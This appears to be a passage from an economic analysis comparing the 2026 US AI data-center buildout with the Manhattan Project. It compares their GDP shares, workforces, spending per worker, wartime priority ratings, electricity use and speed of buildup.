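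Calculating AI's cumulative share of GDP requires figures for earlier years. In a late-2025 column on Advisor Perspectives, Justin Fox reported estimates that the analyst Jens Nordvig extrapolated from Nvidia's revenue. They put AI data centers at 0.3% of GDP in 2023, 0.8% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Adding Goldman Sachs' 1.8% for 2026 gives 4.2%. A second estimate starts from Goldman Sachs' worldwide total of $1.8 trillion since 2022. If the American part was 58% throughout, as in 2026, about $460 billion went into the United States before this year, or 1.5% of a year's GDP, and the cumulative share is 3.4%. The Manhattan Project's was 0.99%, so AI's is again about four times as large. This ratio will keep growing as AI investment continues. If Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027 is right, that year alone will add another two and a half Manhattan Projects.

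The research rows are the least certain. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff economists, describes the same data center capacity as serving research, training and customers, so construction statistics can't separate these uses. The high estimate, which counts new plant at its full price, is 1.4 times the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output. It assumes that half of the five leading developers' new capacity goes to research. If the share were a third, the ratio would be close to 1.

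### Can one company match the bomb?

In constant dollars, AI investment far exceeds the cost of the Manhattan Project. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than the project's total of $31.1 billion.

The share of GDP is a harder test. At a GDP of $32 trillion, the bomb's peak-year share equals $134 billion. All four companies expect to spend more than that this year, though Meta's lowest forecast passes it by only $1 billion. These totals include data centers abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's rough figure for the American part is 70%. For the AI part, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026*, a post on an engineering society's blog, gives about 75%. Applying both to every company produces this:

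| Company | 2026 guidance, billions | Share of US GDP | American part only | American and AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 | 0.69% | 0.48% | 0.36% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 | 0.61–0.64% | 0.43–0.45% | 0.32–0.34% |
| Microsoft | $170 | 0.53% | 0.37% | 0.28% |
| Meta | $135–145 | 0.42–0.45% | 0.30–0.32% | 0.22–0.24% |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | | 0.42% | | |

After both deductions, no company reaches the line. But the percentages are averages, and Alphabet is a borderline case. Fitzgerald quotes it telling investors that the "vast majority" of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. If nearly all of its spending is for AI and 70% is in the United States, Alphabet just reaches the line. The American share may be lower than 70%, though. The United States has 55% of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to research reported by Channel Dive,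 and at that share even Amazon's whole American budget would fall short.

At least one company will probably exceed the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output next year. If the four spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and each company's budget grows at the same rate, Amazon's will reach about $300 billion. Even after both deductions, that would exceed the project's peak share, and Alphabet's budget would narrowly exceed it too.

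### One site against another

K-25, the Manhattan Project's most expensive plant, cost $512 million to the end of 1945, or about $7.4 billion in 2025 dollars. That was 0.23% of GDP in 1944, equivalent to $73 billion now. (This sets the whole bill against one year's output.)

A fair AI counterpart to K-25 is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI and has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, including chips. At that rate, Abilene would cost $49 billion, nearly seven times as much as K-25 in constant dollars. That is 0.15% of national output, about two-thirds of K-25's share.

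This figure is a model's estimate, not Abilene's actual cost, and the site is behind schedule. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that it was due to be finished in March 2026 and may not have full power until the middle of 2027. The partners also cancelled an expansion that would have added nearly a gigawatt. With the expansion, the campus would have cost around $90 billion, or 0.28% of GDP, and would have exceeded K-25 on both measures.

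Some published prices for AI sites seem to leave out the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft puts Hyperion, Meta's two-gigawatt project in Louisiana, at about $30 billion. It puts a 200-megawatt campus at $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the equipment inside. Ten such campuses would match Hyperion's capacity and cost $82 billion, including $26 billion for buildings and power, so the $30 billion probably excludes most of the chips. As a share of GDP, Hyperion is well under half the size of K-25 at $30 billion and slightly larger than K-25 at $82 billion.

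Oak Ridge cost $1.19 billion in total, or 0.53% of 1944 GDP. The same share of GDP today would build a data center campus of about four gigawatts. Adjusting the cost only for inflation gives a campus of 0.4 gigawatts, a third of the capacity of the Abilene campus.

### What popular claims rely on

"Several Manhattan Projects a year" can mean at least three things. In constant dollars, companies are investing the equivalent of 19 whole projects in the United States this year. Measured against the project's cumulative share of GDP, they are investing the equivalent of 1.8. The figure that best fits the phrase, about four, does not represent four whole projects, because it compares this year with the project's peak year, when the Army spent only 43% of the money.

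TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) reports that AI has cost more than the moon landings, the International Space Station and the Manhattan Project combined. It compares the $1.6 trillion that investors have put into AI worldwide since 2013 with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo, but gives no figure for the space station. The claim therefore depends on using inflation-adjusted dollars and counting more than a decade of worldwide investment.

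Measured as a share of GDP, the claim is a close call. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost at just over $300 billion in total and $42 billion in its peak year. The total is about seven times the peak-year cost, which was 0.4% of GDP, so Apollo's cumulative share was nearly 3%. Adding the Manhattan Project brings it to almost 4%. American AI investment since 2022 comes to 3.4–4.2% of GDP, about level with the two programs together, though in constant dollars it is three times their combined cost.

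Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, uses share of GDP when it describes the AI boom as "vastly exceeding the Manhattan or Apollo projects". It puts the boom at 3.5% of GDP, more than eight times the Manhattan Project's peak share. But about $750 billion of the $1 trillion behind that figure is investment in software of every kind, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Data center construction and computers alone came to about 1% of GDP at the time, two and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

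The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the buildout one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history, with "a single goal: building transformative AI". The claim about size is defensible, although Carnegie reaches its figure of 2% of GDP by comparing the big technology companies' spending with American output, and doesn't say how much of that spending is abroad. The claim about a single goal is not defensible. If it were true, the research rows in the table would be as large as the investment rows, but they are at most a third of the size.

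A few comparisons understate the relative size of AI investment. Tunguz lists AI at 1.6% of GDP and the Manhattan Project at 0.9%, a ratio of less than two, but the 0.9% is the project's cumulative share. Using its peak-year share instead would make the ratio nearly four.

### Apollo's two shares

Apollo is usually the second comparison, and published figures for its peak spending range from 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's 0.4% covers only the Apollo program. Berg and Ho describe their 0.8% as the share "dedicated to NASA" at Apollo's peak, so it also includes the agency's other work, such as science missions and aircraft research.

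The 0.8% figure is correct for NASA as a whole, which spent $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.76% of the GDP of about $780 billion over the same twelve months. Tunguz's table mislabels this spending as the "Apollo Program", listing it as $59 billion in 2025 dollars and 0.7% of GDP for 1966. The $59 billion is NASA's entire $5.9 billion adjusted for consumer prices, while Dreier's figure for Apollo alone is $42 billion. A widely shared social media post, which IEEE ComSoc reproduces, gives Apollo 0.6% of GDP, which matches neither NASA's total spending nor Apollo's alone.

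As a share of national output, AI investment in 2026 is about four and a half times Apollo's peak and a little over twice NASA's. Berg and Ho calculated that a national AI project on NASA's scale would cost $244 billion a year. Companies are already investing more than twice that amount in the United States. The high estimate for research alone, $188 billion, is about three-quarters of the $244 billion.

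### Railroads, telecoms and the war

Private investment booms resemble AI investment more closely than government programs do, because companies invested in the hope of profit. These booms were also larger than the Manhattan Project. The averages below come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft.

| Yardstick | Share of US GDP | AI in 2026 (1.8%) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Defense spending, 1943–44 | 40% | 0.05 |
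| Railroads, peak year | Nearly 6% | 0.3 |
| Railroads, average 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 0.8 |
| Interstate highways, average 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| Telecoms, peak | 1.0–1.5% | 1.2–1.8 |
| Electrification, average 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 1.7 |
| Telecoms, average 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| NASA, peak year | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.42% | 4.3 |
| Apollo program, peak year | 0.4% | 4.5 |

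The rows with averages make AI investment look relatively large, because they compare its biggest year so far with averages over decades that include slow years. AI's own average from 2023 to 2026 is 0.8–1.1% of GDP, about the same as for electrification or telecoms and less than half the figure for railroads.

Railroad investment also fluctuated widely. Fox's chart on Advisor Perspectives shows it approaching 6% of GDP in the early 1870s and falling to 0.3% in the depression after 1893. Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, describes the 1870s boom as the last time private investors put 2–3% of GDP into a new infrastructure technology. AI investment would enter that range next year under Goldman Sachs' forecast.

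AI investment is a larger share of GDP than telecom investment was at its peak, by every published estimate of that peak (1.0% to 1.5%). But according to the investment company Vanguard, AI has raised investment as a share of GDP by about 1.1 percentage points from its starting point, slightly less than telecoms (1.2) and railroads (1.3). AI's increase took under four years, while each of the others took about five.

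The *Wall Street Journal* went further, writing that AI is "on track" to dwarf the railroads and the highways (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*). That claim rests on Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be nearly nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share, sustained for eight years. The projection assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centers in the United States by 2032 and are well into building another 118. It is also unstable, since the March draft put the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. For the claim to come true, spending would have to double from its share of the economy so far and stay at that level.

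AI investment is 1.8% of GDP, about a twentieth of the share the United States spent on defense in 1943 and 1944.

### Which ratios hold up

AI investment is larger than the Manhattan Project in constant dollars, whichever index and definition of AI one uses. Even the low estimate for a single year of AI research, $62 billion, is more than the $49 billion the whole project would cost at today's wages.

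Total AI investment is also a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project was, on every estimate of what companies are spending. The multiple ranges from 1.9 in the first quarter of 2026 to about six when ordinary computing is included, so a figure such as "about four times" needs a source and a year.

The two efforts are much closer in size when only American production is counted. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra data center investment consists of imports, and thinks the true share could be higher. The remaining quarter, which draws on American workers and factories, is 0.3% of GDP at the third quarter's rate and 0.45% on Goldman Sachs' figure for the year. The Manhattan Project, which bought nearly everything at home, took 0.42%. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman found that the AI buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mostly because so much of the investment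 goes to imports. Total spending, including imports, is still the right measure of how much money companies are committing. But AI in 2026 and the Manhattan Project in 1944 place about the same strain on the country's own labor and industry.

The remaining comparisons are inconclusive. AI research spending may be half of the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output or well above it. No single company's 2026 spending clearly matches the project's once foreign and unrelated spending is excluded. Whether a large AI campus costs more than K-25 depends on the campus's final size and on whether the price includes the chips.

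## How many people did the bomb take, and how many does AI take?

The Manhattan Project's contractors employed 125,310 people in June 1944, about 0.2% of the American labor force. The same share today would be nearly 400,000 people. There is no comparable total for AI, because its workers aren't on a single payroll. The five leading American developers probably employ around 20,000 people in total. Many more people build data centers and make equipment, but their number can only be roughly estimated. Spending per worker is far higher for AI than it was for the bomb, mostly because the money buys chips that other companies make.

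### Builders first, then operators

Wellerstein traced the usual figure of 125,000 to a once-secret volume on personnel in the Manhattan District's own history. An appendix to it lists the contractors' employees month by month:

| Month | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
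| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

When the payroll peaked, two-thirds of the workers were building plants. Construction employment had peaked at about 90,000 that April, and by November people running the plants or doing research outnumbered the builders. Many construction workers took jobs in operation and maintenance when their work ended. When the bombs fell, total employment was already 30% below its peak.

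Oak Ridge needed far more operators than Hanford. Tennessee Eastman, which ran Oak Ridge's Y-12 uranium plant, had 22,500 employees in August 1945, more than a third of everyone then in operation and research. Wellerstein's chart shows a couple of thousand contractor employees at most at Los Alamos, or less than 2% of the peak payroll. Los Alamos also had an unusually large military staff. The Manhattan District counted 108 officers, 1,917 enlisted men and 236 enlisted women there by November 1945, which brings the laboratory's total to roughly 4,000 people.

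Soldiers may also explain why some histories give a higher peak, since the 125,310 figure covers only contractors. Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public*, for example, gives "approximately 130,000" without a breakdown. The District's enlisted strength peaked at 4,976, and the Army authorized up to 699 officers. Adding both to the contractors' peak gives about 131,000.

That sum would combine figures from different dates, though. Enlisted strength peaked on 1 November 1945, when the contractors had only about 60,000 employees left. Part of the rise was a transfer on paper, because the District had taken over the main Army unit at Los Alamos the day before. Military strength in June 1944 must have been lower, although the government's own civilian employees, whom the contractor figures also omit, could fill some of the gap. The 130,000 may be a fair count of everyone or a generous rounding.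 The District's own introduction rounds down to 120,000. 125,310 is the safer figure because the monthly records support it.

### How many people passed through

The project hired far more people than it ever employed at one time. Wellerstein estimated from a graph that it had about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures by the end of 1946. Those figures are consistent with the 41,060 people still on the payroll.

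The District recorded turnover at its largest employers, each over a different three months:

| Workforce | Period | Peak employment | Monthly turnover | Resignations per dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | April–June 1944 | 43,800 | 20% | 3 |
| Oak Ridge construction | February–April 1944 | 46,600 | 17% | 2 |
| Y-12 operation | January–March 1945 | 22,500 | 6.6% | 1.3 |

With turnover at 20% a month, Hanford's builders had to hire almost 9,000 people every month to stay at full strength. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, at 26%, and the District blamed excessive dust for a quarter of those illnesses. Only 2% gave wages as their reason, but earnings mattered more than that suggests. In August 1943 DuPont, the contractor at Hanford, cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, and turnover rose sharply among steamfitters and electricians. Groves ordered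 the company to raise it to 54 hours. Turnover then fell and recruitment picked up, because longer hours meant more take-home pay.

Wellerstein estimated that about 485,000 of the 610,000 hires came before the end of the war, but this figure is less certain. He assumed that the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month, because that rate came closest to reproducing the total, and then subtracted the hires after August 1945.

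The result depends heavily on that turnover rate. The monthly payrolls from September 1945 to December 1946 add up to about 759,000 worker-months, and 17% of that is 129,000 hires, close to what Wellerstein subtracted. But 17% was the turnover among builders at Oak Ridge, and after the war most of the remaining employees were operators. The project was also shrinking, so it didn't need to replace everyone who left. Y-12's rate of 6.6% would give 50,000 postwar hires and raise the wartime figure to 560,000.

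The number of different people was probably lower than the number of hires. Anyone who quit Hanford and later signed on at Oak Ridge would count twice. From August 1943 the District also ran exit interview offices that tried to talk people out of leaving, and sent workers whom one contractor no longer needed to another on the same project. If each contractor recorded such a move as a departure and a new hire, the total counts many people more than once even though they never left the project. Wellerstein warns that the hires may not all be different people.

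These errors bias the count in opposite directions, so the wartime workforce can reasonably be described as "about half a million," but not more exactly. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000 people over five years, which is consistent with either the number of hires or a somewhat smaller number of individuals.

### The share of the labor force

The American wartime labor force was 53 to 56 million, according to the historical statistics that Wellerstein cites, so the peak payroll was 0.22–0.24% of it. The same share of today's labor force of about 170 million would be roughly 390,000 people. The 485,000 wartime hires were about 0.9% of the labor force. That figure measures how many people worked on the project at some point, but the peak share is a better measure of how many it kept from other work.

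Both percentages leave out suppliers. Veterans Breakfast Club, a veterans' history group, thinks the project probably involved more people indirectly than the 125,000 it employed directly. The project's share of national output, 0.42% in 1944, suggests slightly fewer. If its workers and its suppliers' workers produced as much per head as the average American worker, they would have made up about 0.42% of the labor force, or 230,000 people. About 105,000 of them would have worked for suppliers.

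The same check rules out some larger claims. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's article suggests that the bomb, including all its supporting workers, might have occupied 10% of the American workforce in early 1945. That would be more than 5 million people, and the project's spending in its most expensive year would have been less than $200 for each of them.

### Staff at the AI developers

OpenAI is the only large independent developer with several published headcounts, and they disagree:

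| Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi, in *OpenAI*, an organization chart from The Information |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times* |
| June 2026 | 10,021 | Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* |
| July 2026 | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*, a later version of the chart |

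The figure from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, is more than twice the others. Its page covers the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, and classifies it as a financial services business, so the figure looks more like the result of automated record sorting than a payroll count. The *Financial Times* relied on two people with direct knowledge of OpenAI, so 4,500 seems the better number for the first half of the year. It may be out of date, since OpenAI was planning to grow to about 8,000, with most of the new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales.

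Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* reports that Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, while Google had about 32,000 when it reached a similar level of revenue. Mentat is a small website that collects AI news, so its count is weak evidence. But even if the Anthropic figure is off by half, the company had far fewer employees than Google did at that stage.

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI belong to larger companies, whose total headcounts don't show how many people develop AI. Two crude assumptions give a range. The three together had 1.8 times OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, so if they have as many employees per chip as OpenAI, they employ about 8,000 people. If each is instead about the size of Anthropic, they employ 15,000 in total. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic gives 17,000 to 25,000 people at the five leading developers.

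The employees of the five AI developers are the group to compare with the bomb's researchers. Los Alamos had 4,000 people, about as many as OpenAI. The same share of today's labor force would be 12,500 people, and the five developers together employ one and a half to two times that many.

The comparison slightly overstates AI's relative size because Los Alamos was only one of the project's laboratories. Laboratories in Chicago, Berkeley and New York worked on reactors, plutonium and uranium separation, and counting their staff would narrow or close the gap. The AI developers also employ salespeople and people in offices abroad, so their total staff overstates their domestic research workforce. The evidence so far suggests that the two research efforts employed similar shares of the workforce.

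### Builders, operators and suppliers

Construction workers are harder to count. Official employment statistics sort them by trade and by broad type of building, with no separate category for AI data centers. Adding up the largest crew at every site could count the same workers more than once, much as the Manhattan District's hiring total did. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, so electricians who finish one can start on the next.

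Spending gives a rough estimate of how many construction workers the AI buildout needs. About a third of the price of a data center goes to things other than computing hardware, including electrical and cooling equipment, land and labor. If that share holds for all of this year's $581 billion of American AI investment, it comes to about $185 billion. If on-site labor takes 10% to 30% of that, and a construction worker costs $150,000 a year with benefits and overtime, the buildout would need 120,000 to 370,000 workers. The labor share is a guess, and the estimate is proportional to it.

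The Manhattan Project's 90,000 construction workers would be equivalent to 280,000 people in today's labor force, which falls inside that range. So AI construction may employ a smaller or somewhat larger share of Americans than the Manhattan Project's construction did at its peak.

The biggest difference is probably in the number of people needed to run the facilities. In May 1945 the project had almost 69,000 people in operation and research, equivalent to 215,000 now. Y-12 alone needed more than 20,000, whereas a data center runs with few people near the machines. Public statistics don't separate permanent staff at AI sites from staff at other data centers, so the size of the gap is unknown, but AI operations seem unlikely to employ anywhere near 200,000 people.

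Chip and equipment makers should be counted only if the Manhattan Project's suppliers are too. The chip and equipment makers' headcounts would be a poor guide anyway, because a company that makes AI chips usually makes other products. Share of output is again the most practical method. The domestically produced part of AI investment is 0.3–0.45% of American GDP on Furman's assumption about imports.

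| Group | Manhattan Project | Same share of today's labor force | AI in the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main laboratory, or leading AI developers | 4,000 | 12,500 | 17,000–25,000 |
| Builders | 90,000 | 280,000 | 120,000–370,000 |
| Plant operators and other researchers | 69,000 | 215,000 | No separate figure |
| Everyone, with suppliers at home | 230,000 | 710,000 | 510,000–770,000 |

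(The first three rows come from different dates and overlap, so they don't add up to the last.)

The totals in the last row are close because the two efforts take similar shares of domestic output. Both are calculated as if everyone involved produced an average amount, which is doubtful for AI. Chip designers bring in far more revenue per head than most workers, so the true number of people working on AI is probably near the low end of the estimate or below it.

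Counting imports would add many more workers. Imports equal about 1.35% of American GDP, enough to employ over 2 million people at average American output per worker. Much of the price of an AI chip is profit, which lowers that estimate, but wages in many of the supplying countries are below American levels, which raises it. The people who make the hardware abroad could easily outnumber the workers on the American side.

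### Money per worker

From April to December 1944, the Manhattan Project spent $754 million and averaged about 119,000 contractor employees. That is a rate of $8,500 per worker per year, or $123,000 in 2025 dollars.

| Workforce | Period | Spending per worker, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Mid-1945 | $63,000 (2025 dollars) |
| All Manhattan Project contractors | April–December 1944 | $123,000 (2025 dollars) |
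| Builders of American AI data centers | 2026 | $1.6–4.7 million |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $11 million |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | About $12 million |

The AI rows are only as reliable as their headcounts. The OpenAI figure is its $34 billion of costs divided by 3,000 employees. The Anthropic figure excludes a one-off $2 billion for matching employees' donations and assumes that the company still had 5,000 people. But even large errors in the headcounts would not change the conclusion. With Revelio Labs' headcount of 10,021, OpenAI's expected spending of about $81 billion this year would still be $8 million per employee, more than 60 times the Manhattan Project's figure.

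The gap between an AI developer and Los Alamos, which seem the natural pair to compare, is nearly two-hundredfold. Part of the reason is that a developer's rent helps pay for its suppliers' plant. Los Alamos would have looked much more expensive if it had bought its plutonium from Hanford at a price that covered the reactors.

Anthropic's computing contracts are very large relative to its number of employees. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's October filing, or about $83 million per employee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about $160 million per employee. These sums cover many years, so they don't belong in the table, but they show that the company mostly buys computing.

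Excluding computing costs narrows the gap but does not close it. Anthropic's other operating expenses in the third quarter, which include pay and marketing but again exclude the donations, come to a little over $4 million per employee per year.

Pay is certainly higher in AI than it was on the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan District needed approval from Groves and the Under Secretary of War for any contractor's salary above $9,000 a year, equal to about $165,000 today at consumer prices. University scientists probably got the largest raises on the project, partly to match the pay of colleagues in industry, and the District sometimes agreed to salaries it thought unjustified because it needed the people. OpenAI's research costs in 2025, excluding payments to Microsoft, came to almost $3 million per employee, counting all staff and not just researchers. That figure is an upper limit on average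 research pay, not an estimate of it, but it allows for salaries far above what the War Department would have approved.

Part of the difference comes from productivity growth across the economy. Real output has grown 9.4-fold since 1944 and the labor force about threefold, so the average worker now produces three times as much. Adjusted for that growth, the Manhattan Project's $123,000 per worker would be about $370,000 today.

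For the builders, computing hardware accounts for another factor of three, since it takes about two-thirds of the money and arrives finished from factories elsewhere. Oak Ridge and Hanford also bought machinery from outside suppliers, but their contractors needed tens of thousands of people on site to assemble it, while a data center uses standard equipment. The two factors multiply to about nine, and the gap in the table is between 13 and 38. The rest depends mostly on the guess about labor's share of construction costs, so it would be unwise to look for another cause.

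AI developers now also use AI agents to write code and run experiments that employees would otherwise do. The cost of these agents counts as computing rather than payroll, so using them raises spending and holds down hiring. No one has a sound way to convert that computing into a number of workers, because an agent may do a week's programming in an hour and then fail at something a new graduate could manage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

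## Is AI investment a crash program in anything but size?

AI investment has grown as fast as a crash program, and the companies behind it pay heavily to save time. But they have no right to take scarce materials ahead of other buyers, nobody directs them toward a single goal, and most of what they build serves paying customers. In those respects the buildout is a commercial boom, though the leading developers run research efforts within it that look more like crash programs.

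### How the bomb got to the front of the line

During the war, American factories could not meet every order, so the War Production Board gave each program a priority rating. Manufacturers had to schedule orders by rating, so a later order with a higher rating could go ahead of earlier ones. The board also divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum among government agencies.

On paper, the bomb project had a fairly low priority. According to the Manhattan District's history, the project as a whole received an AA-3 priority rating in July 1942, the same as other war construction. It moved up to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, when other construction moved up too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved the higher ratings for programs such as landing craft, aircraft and rubber, and an ordinary rating helped keep the project secret.

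The project's real advantage was its ability to speed up individual orders. On 26 September 1942, within days of taking command, Groves got permission to assign AAA, the highest priority rating, to any item that would otherwise arrive too late. The board wanted a detailed justification each time, which the project could not give without revealing its purpose. So, under an arrangement no other program had, the project's own liaison officer in Washington approved the ratings and reported each one within 24 hours.

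Early in 1943 the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already carried the rating AA-1. The project's AAA rating put its order first, when an AA-3 rating would have left it behind all of those.

From October 1942 to March 1946 the project used AAA ratings for the items that could delay everything else. These came to a little over $77 million, about 3.5% of its total spending. In the five months to February 1945 the project accounted for 41% of all AAA ratings by value, compared with 23% for the rest of the Army. James Conant, a chemist who helped lead the wartime research, argued in a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum that getting the AAA rating was one of the project's turning points.

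Priority extended to workers as well. When Hanford ran out of pipe fitters, the Army looked for union pipe fitters among its soldiers and released them from active service on condition that they take civilian jobs there. Groves describes this in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects* (2025).

### Silver in place of copper

The Y-12 uranium plant needed enormous magnet coils, normally made with copper. Taking that much copper would have seriously disrupted other war programs, especially the production of artillery shells. In the summer of 1942 the Army therefore asked the Treasury to lend it silver, which also conducts electricity well. The Army first expected to need about 6,000 tons but eventually borrowed 14,700. Inside Science reports that this much silver would form a cube 35 feet on each side.

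The Treasury kept the silver on its daily balance sheets as if it were still in the vault, and the project's accounts excluded its value. Groves put the construction cost of Y-12 at $304 million without the silver, and the silver at more than $300 million. The Manhattan District's history values the silver at about $250 million, and the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* values it at $600 million. Since the weight is the same, the difference must come from the price per ounce, about 58 cents for the lowest figure and $1.40 for the highest.

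Adding the silver's $300 million value to the project's cost would overstate it, because the Army returned all but 0.035% of the metal. The last 67 tons stayed in use at Oak Ridge until 1970. The project did get free use of the silver. At 2.5% a year, roughly what long-term government bonds paid at the time, borrowing $300 million for three years would have cost $23 million, about 1% of the project's total cost.

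The government held the price of copper at about 12 cents a pound during the war, so 14,700 tons would have cost $3.5 million. Borrowing $300 million of silver to avoid buying that copper made sense only if the price of copper no longer reflected its scarcity. In an open market, the Army, the shell makers and everyone else would have bid up the price until some of them bought less. Under rationing, the price stayed fixed and officials decided who went without. The Berkeley Lab's history calls the silver "a solution possible only in wartime".

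The Manhattan Project's dollar cost understates what it took from the economy, because when it jumped ahead of General Electric's other customers, it paid for its equipment but not for the delay to them. Nobody has worked out how much such delays cost. The project tried to limit them by collecting about 4,000 used machine tools from other plants to avoid ordering new ones. When Los Alamos needed seventy tools in early 1944, the project found them at a Long Island aircraft factory that was losing its contracts, and posted an officer inside to stop other agencies from taking them first.

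### AI companies have to outbid other buyers

An AI company that wants scarce chips, memory or a grid connection generally has to pay more, order earlier or build somewhere else. Microsoft has had to pay more for components, and Anthropic pays extra for computing it rents at short notice. Money doesn't always prevent delays, which have occurred at Microsoft's suppliers and at the Abilene campus.

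AI companies have to outbid other buyers for resources, so their spending includes the cost of displacing those buyers. The Army's spending left that cost out because it got its resources through rationing. Comparing spending as a share of GDP therefore makes AI look somewhat larger, relative to the bomb, than its use of real resources justifies. The size of this bias is unknown, but correcting for it would move the comparison in the same direction as the adjustment for imported equipment.

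The federal government could still give AI companies priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put chosen orders ahead of others. Berg and Ho compare this power to the Manhattan Project's AAA rating and report that the government invoked the law more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Electricity

Electricity use allows a comparison in physical units, which rationing and inflation don't distort. But the best-known figure for the Manhattan Project, that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States, is wrong. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, gave it in his 1987 autobiography, and a Department of Energy history repeated it.

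Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the records. Oak Ridge's electricity use peaked at about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945. American power plants were then generating about 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 22.7 billion a month, so Oak Ridge's share was 0.9%. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplied the site. Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 megawatts, about one-eighth of that utility's 2,507-megawatt capacity.

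Data centers consumed 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, five times Oak Ridge's share, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that they would consume 6.7–12% by 2028. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, cites these figures in arguing that data centers should have to report their consumption. The share in 2026 would be about 6–9% if it rose by the same amount each year from 2023 to 2028, or lower if growth is speeding up.

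These figures cover every kind of data center, including those of phone companies and small businesses. The leading AI developers' share can only be estimated roughly. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and the five largest American developers together had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. If all their chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, they needed about 6.7 gigawatts. The United States currently generates an average of roughly 500 gigawatts. With 70% of their capacity in the country and running at full power, the developers would have used about 0.9% of that, the same share as Oak Ridge. The share has probably risen since, because they have added a lot of capacity in 2026.

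Both efforts also strained the power supply more in some places than in others. Requests to connect single data centers now run to thousands of megawatts, according to Maksimov. On two American grids, groups of data centers have switched to backup generators together, and demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, nearly five times the most Oak Ridge could draw. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest level of alert over data centers.

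### Speed

The Manhattan Project grew from almost nothing to its peak in two years, while AI investment has been growing for longer and has not peaked. The AI figures below are Nordvig's estimates for 2023 to 2025 and Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2026.

| Year of the buildup | Manhattan Project, share of GDP | AI investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% (1942) | 0.3% (2023) |
| Second | 0.17% (1943) | 0.8% (2024) |
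| Third | 0.42% (1944) | 1.3% (2025) |
| Fourth | 0.27% (1945) | 1.8% (2026) |

AI investment's share of national output has risen by about half a percentage point every year, twice the Manhattan Project's biggest increase in one year. Each of those increases is also larger than the project's entire share in 1944.

Spending on the bomb grew much faster in proportional terms. The Army's spending rose 21-fold in 1943 and almost tripled in 1944, while AI investment's share of GDP nearly tripled in 2024 and has grown by about 60% and 40% in the two years since. Much of the difference arises because the Army began with no plants, whereas the hyperscalers were already building data centers on a large scale.

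Individual AI sites can also be built very quickly. Berg and Ho report that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be impressive for a project of that kind. Power plants take longer, with those of more than three gigawatts historically taking about five years.

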